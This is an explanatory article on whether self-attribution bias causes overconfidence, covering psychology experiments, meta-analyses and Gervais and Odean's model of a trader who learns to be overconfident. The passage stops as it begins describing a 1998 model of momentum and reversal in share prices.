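# Does crediting success to skill and blaming failure on luck make people overconfident?

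## What are self-attribution bias and overconfidence, and how could one cause the other?

Self-attribution bias is the tendency to credit one's own skill more for successes, and blame it less for failures, than the evidence warrants. Psychologists also call it self-serving attribution. Overconfidence is having more confidence in one's ability or knowledge than the facts support. Since the late 1990s, financial economists have argued that the bias helps cause overconfidence, because people who take too much credit for their successes and too little blame for their failures come to overestimate their ability.

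Suppose a trader beats the market by 10 percentage points one year and trails it by 10 the next. Her results average zero and give no sign of skill. If she attributes half of each result to skill, she counts 5 points in her favour and 5 against, and the two cancel. They cancel at any other share too, as long as she uses the same share in both years. But if she attributes 8 of the 10 points gained to skill and only 2 of the 10 points lost, she comes out 6 points ahead and concludes that she can beat the market by 3 points a year. More experience does not correct the error. After twenty years of alternating gains and losses, she still arrives at 3 points a year, but now bases that belief on a long career.

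The same habit appears outside financial trading. Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, give the example of students who credit high grades to their own intelligence and effort but blame poor grades on unfair tests. Their teachers credit the same high grades to good teaching and blame the poor ones on students who did not prepare.

People can attribute a result to themselves without attributing it to their skill. Zamfir and Dayan (2022), in *Interactions between attributions and beliefs at trial-by-trial level*, describe a student with a low mark in mathematics. She may blame a confusing assignment, which is an external cause; tiredness, which is internal but temporary; or a lack of ability, which is internal and lasting. Only the last explanation gives her much reason to expect low marks in future. Explaining successes and failures differently is also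 not always a bias. A trader with a long and excellent record has some reason to treat one bad year as bad luck.

### Three forms of overconfidence

Researchers have used "overconfidence" for three different errors. Moore and Healy (2008) separated them in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, and most later work uses their terms.

Overestimation is thinking that one's ability or performance is better than it is. A student who believes she got five out of ten questions right, but got only three right, has overestimated her score by two. About 64% of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy counted dealt with this error.

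Overplacement is thinking oneself better than others to a degree the facts do not support. Some people really are above average, so the measure subtracts the real difference from the believed one. If a student thinks she scored 8 and a classmate scored 6, but both scored 7, she believes in a two-point lead that does not exist, and her overplacement is two. If she had really scored 8 and the classmate 6, her overplacement would be zero.

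Overprecision, or miscalibration, is being too sure of one's estimates. Researchers usually measure it with confidence intervals. They ask people questions with numerical answers, such as the length of the Nile, and have them give a range for each that they are 90% sure contains the answer. Over many questions, a well-calibrated person's hit rate, the share of ranges that contain the answer, should be close to 90%. A much lower rate means that the ranges were too narrow.

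Suppose a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Her 90% interval should then extend about 33 points to either side of her best guess. If she believes the standard deviation is only 10 points, her interval will extend only 16.5 points to either side and will contain about 59% of outcomes, even if her best guesses are right on average.

Moore and Healy measured all three errors in the same people. They gave 82 participants 18 ten-question quizzes and asked them to divide 100% probability among the eleven possible scores, for themselves and for another randomly chosen participant. The researchers then took the range of scores in each answer that came closest to a 90% interval. Participants gave these ranges an average probability of 90.5%, but the ranges contained the true score 73.1% of the time. Earlier studies, which mostly asked people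 about quantities they knew little about, had found that the true answer fell within such ranges 30% to 50% of the time.

The other two errors, overestimation and overplacement, tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.64 across the 18 quizzes. On hard quizzes participants overestimated their own scores by 0.79 points on average, yet placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to others. On easy quizzes they underestimated their scores by 0.22 points and placed themselves 0.48 points too high. Moore and Healy's explanation is that a participant has a rough idea of how she did and a worse idea of how others did, so she bases both guesses partly on what she expected beforehand, and relies on that expectation more when guessing about others. If she expected scores around 5 and everyone in fact scored 1, she might guess 2 for herself and 3 for the others, overestimating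 her own score while underplacing herself.

Researchers disagree about how far the three errors share a source. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, found that people who overestimated or overplaced themselves on one task were only slightly more likely to do so on another, while overprecision carried over between tasks much more strongly. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, used methods from personality research and concluded that all three errors share a common core that is stable over time. Even if they are right, we still don't know whether one good year would raise all three.

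### From outcome to confidence

The causal claim runs in four steps.

1. An outcome occurs. The trader's year turns out well or badly.
2. She explains it, by skill, by luck or by some mixture. Self-attribution bias enters here, as an error about the causes of a past event.
3. She revises her belief about her own skill, by a large amount after a success and by a small amount after a failure.
4. Over a mixed record the rises outweigh the falls, and her confidence ends above what the record supports.

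Self-attribution bias leads most directly to overestimation, because it inflates a trader's belief about her own ability. It doesn't necessarily lead to overplacement, because she may think other traders have become just as skilled and so rank herself no higher than before.

Self-attribution bias is connected even less directly to overprecision, because a belief about skill is different from the width of an interval. Suppose the trader at first expects to match the market next year, give or take 20 points. After a flattering reading of her record, she expects to beat it by 3 points, again give or take 20. She now overestimates herself, but her interval has only moved from between −20 and +20 to between −17 and +23, so it is no narrower. Conversely, a forecaster with a modest view of her talents may state narrow ranges because few alternatives come to mind. For the claim to cover overprecision,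 the trader has to think of her skill as the accuracy of her information and state narrower ranges as a result.

The quiz data give some reason for caution about this last link. On the hard quizzes, where overestimation was common, the participants who overestimated themselves most tended to state wider ranges (correlation 0.47). Moore and Healy add that their theory accounts for errors of estimation and placement but does little to predict when overprecision will occur.

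Overconfidence may also cause self-attribution bias. Zamfir and Dayan had people steer a token through a rotating maze against the clock, and asked them every two rounds why the last one had gone as it did and how good they thought they were. The higher participants rated their own skill, the more credit they took for wins and the less blame for losses. Okamoto and colleagues found something similar with a game in which players hit cartoon moles on a touchscreen. Feedback depended on the player's aim in some stretches and on chance in others, and players had to say which was in force. They chose "skill" more often after good feedback than after bad. In the mathematical model that best fit these choices, players treated the zone that counted as a good hit as almost twice its real size. If this interpretation is right, players blame luck partly because they overrate their ability, since a player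 who is sure that she hit the target will naturally suspect the feedback. A correlation between the bias and overconfidence therefore cannot show which caused the other.

### Why economists took up the idea

Many private investors keep trading heavily even though it lowers their returns. In one sample of 78,000 clients of an American discount broker in the 1990s, the accounts that traded most earned about the same as the others before trading costs and much less after them. This is surprising because investors can measure their returns, which gives them extensive feedback, as Daniel and Hirshleifer (2016) point out in *Overconfident Investors, Predictable Returns, and Excessive Trading*. An overconfident trader should lose money, notice the losses and reconsider.

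Self-attribution bias would explain why experience does not correct overconfidence. Investors with high returns credit their skill and become more confident, while those with low returns blame bad luck, so their confidence does not fall by as much. Earlier models had simply assumed overconfidence, so theorists were drawn to an explanation of how it could grow out of experience. Simon Gervais and Terrance Odean built a mathematical model of traders on this idea in 2001. If the idea is right, overconfidence should be greatest after a run of success, which researchers can check.

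Overconfidence that persists despite feedback is well documented outside the stock market too. Economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters were on average 53% confident in their forecasts but right only 23% of the time, according to an analysis of 16,559 forecasts described in The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). Tournament chess players get even clearer feedback, because each has a public rating that changes with their results. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 rated players with an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. They put their true strength 89 points above their rating, which means they expected to outscore an equally rated opponent by nearly two to one. A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the strength they claimed.

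Persistence alone is not evidence of self-attribution bias, however. Moore and Healy's participants learned their scores after every quiz, but their errors in estimating those scores did not decline steadily over 18 rounds. The researchers had expected this, without assuming any bias in how people explain their results, because the difficulty of each new quiz was unknown. Even a sensible person would rely on prior expectations and misjudge their scores on hard and easy quizzes again.

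### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who blame luck for their failures do not necessarily become overconfident as a result, though writers on the subject often assume they do. Connecting the two requires answering three questions, and evidence on one is not evidence on the others.

When researchers ask people to explain their successes and failures, people often explain the two differently. Players in both the maze and the mole game credited themselves more readily when things went well.

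To test whether confidence responds unequally to success and failure, researchers have to measure it before and after an outcome and compare the rise after a success with the fall after a failure. The result can differ from what people's explanations of their outcomes suggest. In the maze game, players credited their wins to their own ability, and they revised their skill ratings more after outcomes they had explained that way. But Zamfir and Dayan also estimated a learning rate, the fraction of each surprise that goes into the new rating, and it was lower for wins than for losses. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, Roberts, Hastie and Todorov (2025) had more than 12,000 people guess the results of fair coin tosses. The more often people guessed right, the more they tended to credit skill. Yet when they predicted how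 many of the next 20 tosses they would call correctly, where the best prediction is always 10, the unlucky guessers' predictions were further below 10 than the lucky guessers' were above it. Roberts and colleagues note that how people explain an outcome doesn't determine what they expect next, since someone can put a success down to luck and expect the luck to last.

The unequal response to success and failure could explain the overconfidence that researchers observe only if it were large enough and produced the right form of the error. A trader whose opinion of her skill rises after every good year may still set her confidence intervals too narrow for some other reason. In Moore and Healy's quizzes, confidence exceeded accuracy in every round, including the first, when participants had hardly any results to explain away.

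## What did the early psychology experiments show?

Economists who write about self-attribution bias usually cite a few psychology papers from the 1970s. Wolosin, Sherman and Till (1973) studied how people assign responsibility for success and failure. Langer and Roth (1975) instead studied how the order of wins and losses affects people's belief in their own skill. Miller and Ross (1975) reviewed the research on success and failure and were sceptical of much of it, although later writers often cite their review as plain support for the bias.

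### Early wins in a coin-tossing game

In *Heads I Win, Tails It's Chance*, Langer and Roth asked undergraduates to predict 30 coin tosses. An experimenter tossed the coin in front of each student, who called heads or tails while it was in the air. The researchers told the students that the study was about how subtle social cues affect performance. They had decided beforehand which calls would count as correct, and every student got exactly 15 right.

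Three groups of students each called 30 coin tosses and got 15 right, but the order of their wins differed. One group won 7 of the first ten tosses, 5 of the next ten and 3 of the last ten. A second group had the same sequence in reverse, and a third won 5 in each block of ten. Afterwards, students with early wins rated themselves better at predicting such outcomes than the others did, remembered more correct calls and expected to get more of the next 100 right. The groups did not differ in how well they thought they would do if distracted or how much they expected to improve with practice.

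So early wins can create an illusion of skill at a task that involves none. This effect is different from explaining successes and failures unequally. Suppose a student raises her opinion of her skill by 2 points after each win and lowers it by 1 point after each loss. After 15 wins and 15 losses she is 15 points up, whatever order they came in, so this bias alone would produce no difference between the groups. Suppose another student raises or lowers her opinion by 1 point after each toss but stops paying attention after ten. She ends 4 points up if her wins came early and 4 points down if they came late. She therefore shows the effect that Langer and Roth found, even though she treats wins and losses alike.

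Crediting success to skill and blaming failure on luck may still have played a part. A student who wins seven of the first ten tosses may decide she is good at it and blame her later losses on chance. The experiment cannot show whether this happened.

Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, repeated the experiment online with 289 people, using the same three orders and the same five questions. People whose wins came early remembered 1.5 more correct calls than those whose wins came late, and expected 5.7 more in the next 100. They also rated their skill 6 points higher on a 100-point scale and their likely performance under distraction 8 points higher. Both groups expected the same improvement with practice. The differences were at most 0.4 of a standard deviation, and only the difference in remembered wins passed the significance threshold, which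 the researchers had made stricter to allow for five comparisons. An earlier meta-analysis had found an average effect of 0.89, but it pooled only four experiments, with 312 participants in all. Eben and colleagues suggest that their online players may have suspected the program of deciding the results, whereas a student watching a real coin could imagine picking up some cue from it.

The same team found the effect of early wins on people's ratings again in a second experiment, according to FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a public record of replications. *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* (2013) counted five older experiments with sequences of this kind. The sense of control was strongest after early wins in four of them and after late wins in the other.

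The 2013 paper also raises a problem about memory. A student who wrongly remembers 17 correct calls out of 30 has some reason to expect more than 50 out of the next 100, even if she has not misjudged the cause of any result. The replication data fit this explanation rather well. The difference in remembered wins, scaled from 30 tosses to 100, was 4.9, and the difference in expected wins was 5.7. Most of the extra confidence could therefore come from misremembering the results rather than misjudging their causes.

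Early wins may have raised confidence more than early losses lowered it. In the replication, early winners expected 4.5 more correct calls in the next 100 than people with evenly spread results did, while early losers expected only 1.2 fewer. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the pattern may be due to chance.

### Credit for success and blame for failure

Wolosin, Sherman and Till came closer to the economists' claim in *Effects of Cooperation and Competition on Responsibility Attribution after Success and Failure*. They had people work with a partner or compete against one, and asked them afterwards how responsible they were for the result. People took more responsibility for success than for failure. Joint tasks are useful for this kind of research because the shares of credit must add up to 100%, so if two partners each claim 60% of the credit for the same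 success, at least one of them is wrong.

Other researchers gave people an unfamiliar test, told them at random that they had done well or badly, and asked them to explain their result. Because the feedback was random, the two groups were equally able on average, so any difference between their explanations cannot come from a difference in ability.

Comparing only people who succeeded with people who failed cannot show whether the first group is taking extra credit or the second is dodging blame. Researchers also need a third group, which is told that its results were average. Suppose people rate how much their own ability mattered at 7 out of 10 after a success and 4 after a failure. If the third group also answers 4, the people who succeeded are taking extra credit and those who failed are not dodging blame. If it answers 7, the reverse is true.

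Dale Miller and Michael Ross examined credit and blame separately in their review, *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality: Fact or Fiction?* They found some support for the claim that people take extra credit for success, and very little for the claim that people deny blame for failure. This is only half of the bias economists describe, but half would be enough to make a trader overconfident. Suppose a trader gains 10 points one year and loses 10 the next. If she attributes 8 of the points gained and 5 of the points lost to skill, she concludes that she can beat the market by 1.5 points a year. That is half the error she would make if she also excused her losses. Gervais and Odean's model fits this reading of the evidence, since its traders give extra weight only to their successes.

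### How the pattern could arise without vanity

Miller and Ross also argued that people could take extra credit for success without wanting to flatter themselves. Someone honestly trying to work out what had happened might give the same answers, for three reasons.

People intend to succeed and usually expect to. A student who has studied hard and expects a good mark already has an explanation when she gets one. A bad mark conflicts with what she knows about her preparation, so she looks for a cause she hadn't considered, such as an odd choice of questions. Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny (2008), in *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias*, add that people hardly look for a cause when things go as they expected. They look for one after a surprise, when they have already counted their own ability and effort as reasons to expect success.

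Success also tends to follow effort more visibly than failure does. When someone tries harder and her results improve, she naturally connects the two. If she keeps failing, she may change what she does and still get the same results. Shepperd and colleagues describe a boy who asks a girl for a date and is turned down. He washes, brushes his teeth and asks again, then tries a haircut, new clothes and flowers. If she still says no, he may reasonably conclude that the problem is not with him.

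The third reason is that people often misunderstand what it means to control an outcome. If a light comes on 40 times out of 50 when someone presses a button, and also 40 times out of 50 when she doesn't, the button does nothing. But if she counts only how often the light followed a press, she will remember 40 successes and think she caused them. She makes this mistake more easily when the outcome she wants is frequent, so she is more likely to feel in control when she succeeds than when she fails.

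Later studies gave good support to the idea that expectations affect this bias. Some early experiments had found that men gave more self-serving explanations than women, but they used tasks, such as a dart game, at which men expected to do well and women did not. When researchers chose tasks at which women expected to excel and men expected to do poorly, women showed the larger bias. People who generally expect to do badly, including those with depression or low self-esteem, also show less bias.

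The explanation from expectations is awkward for the theory of overconfident traders. If a trader excuses her losses because she expected to win, she must have thought well of herself before she had any results to explain. The bias would then preserve her overconfidence and perhaps add to it, but something else would have had to start it. By the same process, a trader who expected to fail would put her gains down to luck and remain underconfident.

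### The case for a motive

Several psychologists replied that expectations and faulty reasoning could not account for everything. In an experiment Miller himself published in 1976, people explained their test results in a more self-serving way when told the test was well validated than when told it was new and unproven. This is hard to explain as honest inference, because a validated test gives better evidence about ability, so people who fail it should blame their ability more readily. The result makes sense if people care more about their self-image when the test matters.

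Ross, Miller's co-reviewer, also reported evidence of a motive. In *Facilitation of ego-biased attributions by means of self-serving observer feedback*, Sicoly and Ross (1977) told 70 women that they had succeeded or failed at a social sensitivity task, and asked how much personal responsibility they accepted. Sicoly and Ross reported that people enhanced themselves after success and protected themselves after failure, in ways that reasoning without a motive could not readily explain.

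Miron Zuckerman reviewed the literature in 1979 and disputed both of Miller and Ross's conclusions. He found self-serving explanations of failure as well as success in most types of experiment, and he discussed processes that can suppress or reverse the effect. He judged that a wish to protect or raise self-esteem explained the results better than information processing did. Twenty years later, a meta-analysis by Campbell and Sedikides found that the bias was larger when people's self-image was threatened.

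By then few researchers still thought they had to choose between expectations and motives. Tetlock and Levi had called the dispute inconclusive in 1982, and Anderson and Slusher (1986), in *Relocating Motivational Effects*, noted that it had gone on for more than 15 years and proposed a model that combined both kinds of cause. The dispute was hard to settle because each explanation can account for the evidence offered for the other. Expecting to do well can explain why a confident person blames an unfair test, but she may expect to do well because she likes to think well of herself. And people who want to believe something still need some evidence for it.

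Shepperd and colleagues show how the two can work together through different standards of proof. People ask whether they can believe a welcome conclusion and accept modest evidence for it, but they ask whether they must believe an unwelcome one and look for reasons not to. After a good year, a trader needs only a few clever decisions to conclude that she is skilled. After a bad year, she could find just as many poor decisions, but she asks whether they prove that she lacks skill, and they seldom do. She can examine real evidence both times and feel objective.

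The dispute matters for finance because the two explanations imply different effects of high stakes. Large sums of money might make people more careful if the bias comes from careless reasoning. But if people are protecting their self-esteem, a professional whose reputation depends on her results may be more biased than a student playing for small sums. Miller's experiment with the validated test favours the self-esteem explanation, though a laboratory test is very different from a career.

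People may also give flattering explanations to impress others without believing them, in which case the explanations would not make them overconfident. For example, a fund manager who blames the market in a letter to clients may privately think that she made a mistake, and may have lowered her opinion of her own skill by the right amount. Audiences clearly affect what people claim, but they do not always make people boast more. In one experiment, people claimed more credit for their group's success when they thought their answers would stay private than when they thought the whole group would see them.

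### How large the difference is, and for whom

The broadest attempt to measure the bias is a meta-analysis of 266 studies by Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004), *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* They measured how much more people attributed good events than bad ones to causes that were internal to the person, lasting, and at work in many areas of life. The average difference (*d*) was 0.96 standard deviations. If the answers follow bell curves, the typical explanation of a good event scores higher on these qualities than about 83% of explanations of bad events, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

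| Samples | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.96 |
| United States | 1.05 |
| Other Western countries | 0.70 |
| Asian | 0.30 |
| People without a mental disorder | 1.28 |
| General community | 1.08 |
| People with a mental disorder | 0.48 |
| Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder | 0.55 |
| Anxiety | 0.46 |
| Depression | 0.21 |

The bias appeared in nearly all samples and was strongest in children and older adults. The differences between groups do little to settle the dispute about motive. People in many Western countries tie their self-worth closely to individual achievement, which would give them a stronger motive to explain results in their own favour. But people with depression tend to expect failure, which would reduce the bias even if nobody had such a motive. For economists, the differences between countries matter more in practice. A theory that derives overconfidence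 from self-attribution bias predicts that, other things being equal, American traders will learn to be overconfident more readily than Asian ones, so evidence from one country may not apply to another.

Studies of organised sport, where people explain real wins and losses, found a smaller effect in the same direction. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of self-serving attribution biases in the competitive context* (Allen, Robson and colleagues, 2019) combined 69 studies of 10,515 athletes. The difference between how athletes explained successes and failures was 0.62 standard deviations for their own and 0.63 for their team's. Athletes also claimed a larger personal share of their team's successes than of its failures, by 0.28 standard deviations, although that estimate used only four results. The researchers found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings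 more readily than null ones, so the true averages may be lower.

None of these figures measures how wrong people are. People choose work and sports that suit them and then practise, so they may be responsible for a larger share of their successes than of their failures. Experiments that assign success and failure at random avoid this problem, but a meta-analysis that combines them with studies of everyday events does not. A *d* of 0.96 is therefore strong evidence that people explain good and bad events differently, but much weaker evidence of how far their explanations differ from an unbiased person's.

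### Explanations and confidence, measured apart

In the economists' argument, people's explanations for success and failure change their beliefs about their own skill, but the early experiments seldom measured both the explanations and the beliefs. Langer and Roth measured confidence by asking students how many of the next 100 tosses they would call correctly, but none of their five questions asked why the students had won or lost. The studies of success and failure asked people why they had done well or badly, but seldom asked how well they expected to do next time or how sure they were of that.

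Many of the explanations researchers recorded have little to do with skill. Mullen and Riordan's *Self‐Serving Attributions For Performance In Naturalistic Settings* collected 91 tests of the bias in sport. Only 21 concerned ability, while 21 concerned effort, 21 task difficulty, 21 luck, and 7 a general scale from internal to external causes. An athlete who attributes a win to effort takes credit for it without claiming lasting ability.

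When Gervais and Odean built their model in 2001, they took from psychology the finding that people claim too much credit for success. They had to assume how much this changes what a trader believes about herself, because they didn't have data from experiments that controlled the feedback and tracked people's beliefs from one outcome to the next. Later experimenters collected such data.

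## How does the Gervais and Odean model turn success into overconfidence?

Gervais and Odean (2001), in *Learning to be Overconfident*, model a trader who does not know how good she is and has to work it out from her own record. She reasons correctly except that she gives herself too much credit each time she succeeds. They use the model to examine how overconfident this error makes her, whether her overconfidence fades with experience, and how it affects the market she trades in.

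### A trader who does not know her own ability

In each period a security pays an amount that nobody knows in advance. Before the payout is announced, the trader receives a signal about it, perhaps from studying a company's accounts. The signal is either real information, which gives the payout exactly, or pure noise, and she can't tell which when she trades. Her ability is the probability that a signal is real. It is either high (H) or low (L), and it never changes. In the example used here, H is 0.9 and L is 0.5.

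At the end of the period the payout becomes public, and the trader compares it with her signal. She has had a success if the two match; if they differ, the signal was noise and she has had a failure. Success therefore depends on whether her signal was correct, not on whether she made money. She can lose money on a correct signal if other people's orders have pushed the price too high, and she can profit by luck when her signal is worthless.

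A market maker, the dealer who sets the price, sees the same record of successes and failures as the trader. He learns from it without bias, so his estimate of her ability is the Bayesian benchmark, the estimate that follows from the rules of probability.

### Learning with and without the bias

Suppose that before her first trade the probability that her ability is high is *p*. After *s* successes in *t* periods, the correct probability is

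P(H) = *p* Hˢ(1 − H)ᵗ⁻ˢ / [ *p* Hˢ(1 − H)ᵗ⁻ˢ + (1 − *p*) Lˢ(1 − L)ᵗ⁻ˢ ]

The formula compares how likely her record would be with high ability and with low ability. A success is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely with high ability as with low, so each success multiplies the odds that her ability is high by 1.8. A failure is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely, so each failure divides those odds by five.

The biased trader uses the same formula but multiplies H by a learning bias factor, γ, for every success:

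P*(H) = *p* (γH)ˢ(1 − H)ᵗ⁻ˢ / [ *p* (γH)ˢ(1 − H)ᵗ⁻ˢ + (1 − *p*) Lˢ(1 − L)ᵗ⁻ˢ ]

If γ is 1 she has no bias. If γ is 2, each success multiplies her odds by 3.6 instead of 1.8. Each failure still divides them by five, as it should, so she makes no excuses for her failures. (With these numbers γH is 1.8, which cannot be a probability. It is only the weight she gives to a success.)

Her expected ability is the average of H and L, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Gervais and Odean measure overconfidence as her biased expected ability divided by the unbiased figure. A ratio of 1 means she rates her ability as the evidence warrants, and 1.2 means she overrates it by 20%.

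### Six successes in ten

Suppose a trader starts with even odds of having high or low ability, has a γ of 2, and succeeds in six of her first ten periods. A low-ability trader has a 21% chance of succeeding exactly six times, and a high-ability trader has about a 1% chance. The correct odds are therefore about 18 to 1 that her ability is low, and her unbiased expected ability is 0.52.

The biased trader gives each of her six successes double weight. This multiplies the odds she gives to having high ability by 2⁶, or 64, to about 3.5 to 1. She puts her expected ability at 0.81, which is 56% higher than an unbiased trader's estimate from the same record.

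Other records over the same ten periods give very different results:

| Successes in ten | Unbiased expected ability | Biased expected ability | Overconfidence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.502 | 0.565 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.521 | 0.811 | 1.56 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.894 | 1.42 |
| 8 | 0.826 | 0.900 | 1.09 |
| 9 | 0.890 | 0.900 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.899 | 0.900 | 1.00 |

The trader's confidence rises with each success, but her overconfidence rises and then falls. With four successes, her failures outweigh her successes even though she takes too much credit for them. With nine, she is almost certain that she is highly able, and the evidence supports that belief. She is most overconfident when her record is good enough to convince a biased person of her ability but not an unbiased one.

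In this model overestimation also produces overprecision, because a trader's ability is the accuracy of her information. Suppose the payout has a standard deviation of $10, and her signal is $10 above the mean. After six successes, an unbiased trader would expect a payout $5.20 above the mean, with a standard deviation of about $8.50. The biased trader expects a payout $8.10 above the mean, with a standard deviation of about $5.90, so her best guess is too extreme and her confidence interval is too narrow.

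### Why overconfidence peaks early in a career

On average, traders in the model become more overconfident at first and then less so. With the numbers above and half the traders highly able, average overconfidence is 5% after one period, 11% after five and 13% after twelve. It then declines slowly, to 9% after fifty periods and 5% after a hundred.

Overconfidence starts low because a new trader has few successes to overcount. It later declines because good and bad luck tend to balance over a longer record. Over a long record, an unbiased person who starts out thinking high and low ability equally likely should conclude that a trader probably has high ability only if the trader succeeds at least 73% of the time, while the biased trader reaches that conclusion about herself at 56%. A low-ability trader succeeds half the time on average, so she needs only a little luck to reach 56%. She has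 a 38% chance of doing so over ten periods and a 14% chance over a hundred.

Low-ability traders therefore account for most of the overconfidence. After ten periods they overrate themselves by 20% on average, compared with 5% for high-ability traders. After fifty periods, they still overrate themselves by 17%, compared with less than 0.1% for high-ability traders. A high-ability trader learns her true ability even if she is biased, and she learns it sooner than an unbiased trader would, because the bias raises her estimate of herself towards the correct value.

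### When experience never corrects the error

A low-ability trader may never learn that her ability is low. In the long run she fails about as often as she succeeds. A success and a failure together should multiply the odds she gives to having high ability by 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. If γ is 2, they multiply the odds by 0.72, so she still learns that her ability is low, but slowly. If γ is 3, they multiply the odds by 1.08, so she becomes more certain that her ability is high the longer she trades. Her overconfidence ratio then approaches H/L, which is 1.8.

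The threshold between the two cases is 1/0.36, or 25/9, about 2.78. For other abilities it is

γ* = (L/H) × [(1 − L)/(1 − H)]⁽¹⁻ᴸ⁾ᐟᴸ

So a mild bias delays learning and a strong one prevents it. In the earlier example, by contrast, the trader credited skill with more of her gains than of her losses, and her error never shrank.

The threshold is as high as 2.78 because the example uses success rates of 90% and 50%, which are easy to tell apart. If a good trader were right 55% of the time and a poor one 50%, the threshold would be only 1.01, so overweighting each success by slightly more than 1% would be enough to mislead a poor trader permanently. Her lasting error would be smaller, though, because she could never overrate her ability by more than 10%.

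For the same reason, the effect of a given γ depends on the success rates of high- and low-ability traders. If those rates are 90% and 50%, a γ of 2 makes one success count for slightly more than two. If they are 55% and 50%, a success is such weak evidence of ability that the same γ makes it count for about eight. Researchers therefore cannot estimate γ in one setting and apply it unchanged to another.

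The tournament chess players still overrated themselves after an average of nearly 19 years of play. A mild bias would explain this only if the overconfidence faded very slowly. A strong bias would explain it more easily, but so would many other causes.

### Effects on trading, prices and profits

Gervais and Odean placed their trader in a kind of market that the economist Albert Kyle described in 1985. Liquidity traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the payout, such as needing cash. The market maker sees only the total of all orders, so he cannot tell whether a large purchase comes from the informed trader or from someone with savings to invest. He sets the price at his best estimate of the payout and breaks even on average. The informed trader knows that a larger order will move the price against her, so she chooses the size she expects to earn the most.

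If her overconfidence ratio is κ, she trades √(κ/(2 − κ)) times as many shares on any given signal as an unbiased trader with the same record. The variance of the price is κ times as large. Her expected profit is √(κ(2 − κ)) times as large, so overconfidence lowers it. These results hold only while κ is below 2, because beyond that point she would want to place an unlimited order. Since κ cannot exceed H/L, assuming that H is less than twice L is enough to keep it below 2.

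The table below applies these results to the trader with six successes in ten. As before, the payout has a standard deviation of $10, and the liquidity traders' combined order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares.

| | Unbiased | Biased (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought on a signal $10 above the mean | 1,000 | 1,875 |
| Standard deviation of the price | $3.68 | $4.59 |
| Average profit per period that she expects | $2,600 | $7,600 |
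| Average profit per period that she earns | $2,600 | $2,160 |

The biased trader buys nearly twice as many shares as an unbiased trader would and earns 17% less. The market maker knows she is overconfident, so he raises the price by less for each share she buys, but she buys so many more that she still pays too much. The profit she gives up goes to the liquidity traders, who lose less than they would against an unbiased trader.

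An unbiased trader would buy 1,000 shares on this signal whether her expected ability was 0.5 or 0.9. If her information were better, she would want to buy more, but the market maker would know it was better and would move his price more in response to her order. These two effects cancel, so in the model an observer can infer overconfidence from an unusually large order but can't infer anything about skill.

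Gervais and Odean's result on profits fits the private investors described earlier only loosely. The trader in the model has real information and always makes money on average, but her overconfidence reduces her profits because her trades move the price against her. The clients of the American discount broker mostly traded in amounts too small to move prices. They were hurt by trading costs, which the model leaves out.

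The trader also keeps making money, which matters for the theory because losses do not drive her out of the market. Daniel, Hirshleifer and Subrahmanyam suggest in *Investor Psychology and Security Market Under- and Overreactions* (1998) that people who grow rich through successful investment may become more overconfident. The traders with the most money to invest may therefore also be among the more overconfident.

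### What the model assumes

Gervais and Odean assume the bias and derive its consequences. Nothing in the model explains why γ should be greater than 1. It is therefore close to true by construction that a trader who overcounts her successes ends up overconfident. The less obvious results are that the best records produce little overconfidence, that overconfidence peaks early, and that a bias above a certain size prevents learning altogether.

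*Modeling Behavioral Biases in Economics and Finance*, Gervais's syllabus for a doctoral course he taught in 2026, lists the 2001 model with eleven other papers on how biased beliefs arise. Some of those papers start from the benefits of thinking well of oneself, such as greater motivation.

The model also assumes that the trader begins with the correct odds. In *It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation*, Hestermann and Le Yaouanq (2019) instead assume a decision-maker who starts out with too high an opinion of himself and then applies the rules of probability without error. His results depend on his ability and on his surroundings, such as the difficulty of the task or the quality of his colleagues, and he is not certain of either. When he fails, he reasonably suspects his surroundings, because he is fairly sure of his ability. His initial overconfidence therefore produces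 what looks to an observer like self-attribution bias.

Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, reached a similar result without assuming that people are too optimistic in general. In his model, people disagree about which actions work, and each person chooses the one that looks best to them. They are therefore more likely to choose an action whose chances of success they have overestimated than one they have underestimated. When it fails, they blame outside factors because they still think they chose well.

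The timing of overconfidence could help distinguish these explanations from Gervais and Odean's. Suppose a new trader in their model had no learning bias but put the odds of high ability at 9 to 1 when the correct odds were even. She would overrate her ability by 23% on her first day. On average, the error would fall to 21% after one period and 19% after two. A trader with γ above 1 and correct starting odds begins with no error and develops one. To tell the two apart, researchers need to observe people from the start of their careers, because both may look the same later, when their overconfidence is fading.

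The model also assumes that feedback is perfectly clear. The trader always finds out whether her signal was real, while an investor whose shares rise 4% in a year seldom knows whether she understood the company or was lucky. Vague feedback gives a biased person more room for interpretation, and it also changes which results she notices. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026), in *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, argue that investors judge themselves by the shares they have sold and overlook those they still hold. Investors tend to sell their winners and keep their losers, so the record they look at is better than their full record. This can make them overconfident even if they weigh each gain and loss correctly, without the bias that γ measures.

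Finally, the trader in the model learns about herself only by checking her signals. The trader with six successes expects to earn $7,600 a period and earns $2,160, but she never compares the two. A real trader who kept accounts would see the shortfall and have another reason to doubt herself.

### An earlier model of confidence and share prices

Daniel, Hirshleifer and Subrahmanyam had already built self-attribution bias into a market model in 1998 to explain two patterns in share prices. Shares that have done well over the past six to twelve months tend to keep doing well for a while (momentum), but over several years past winners tend to fall back (reversal).

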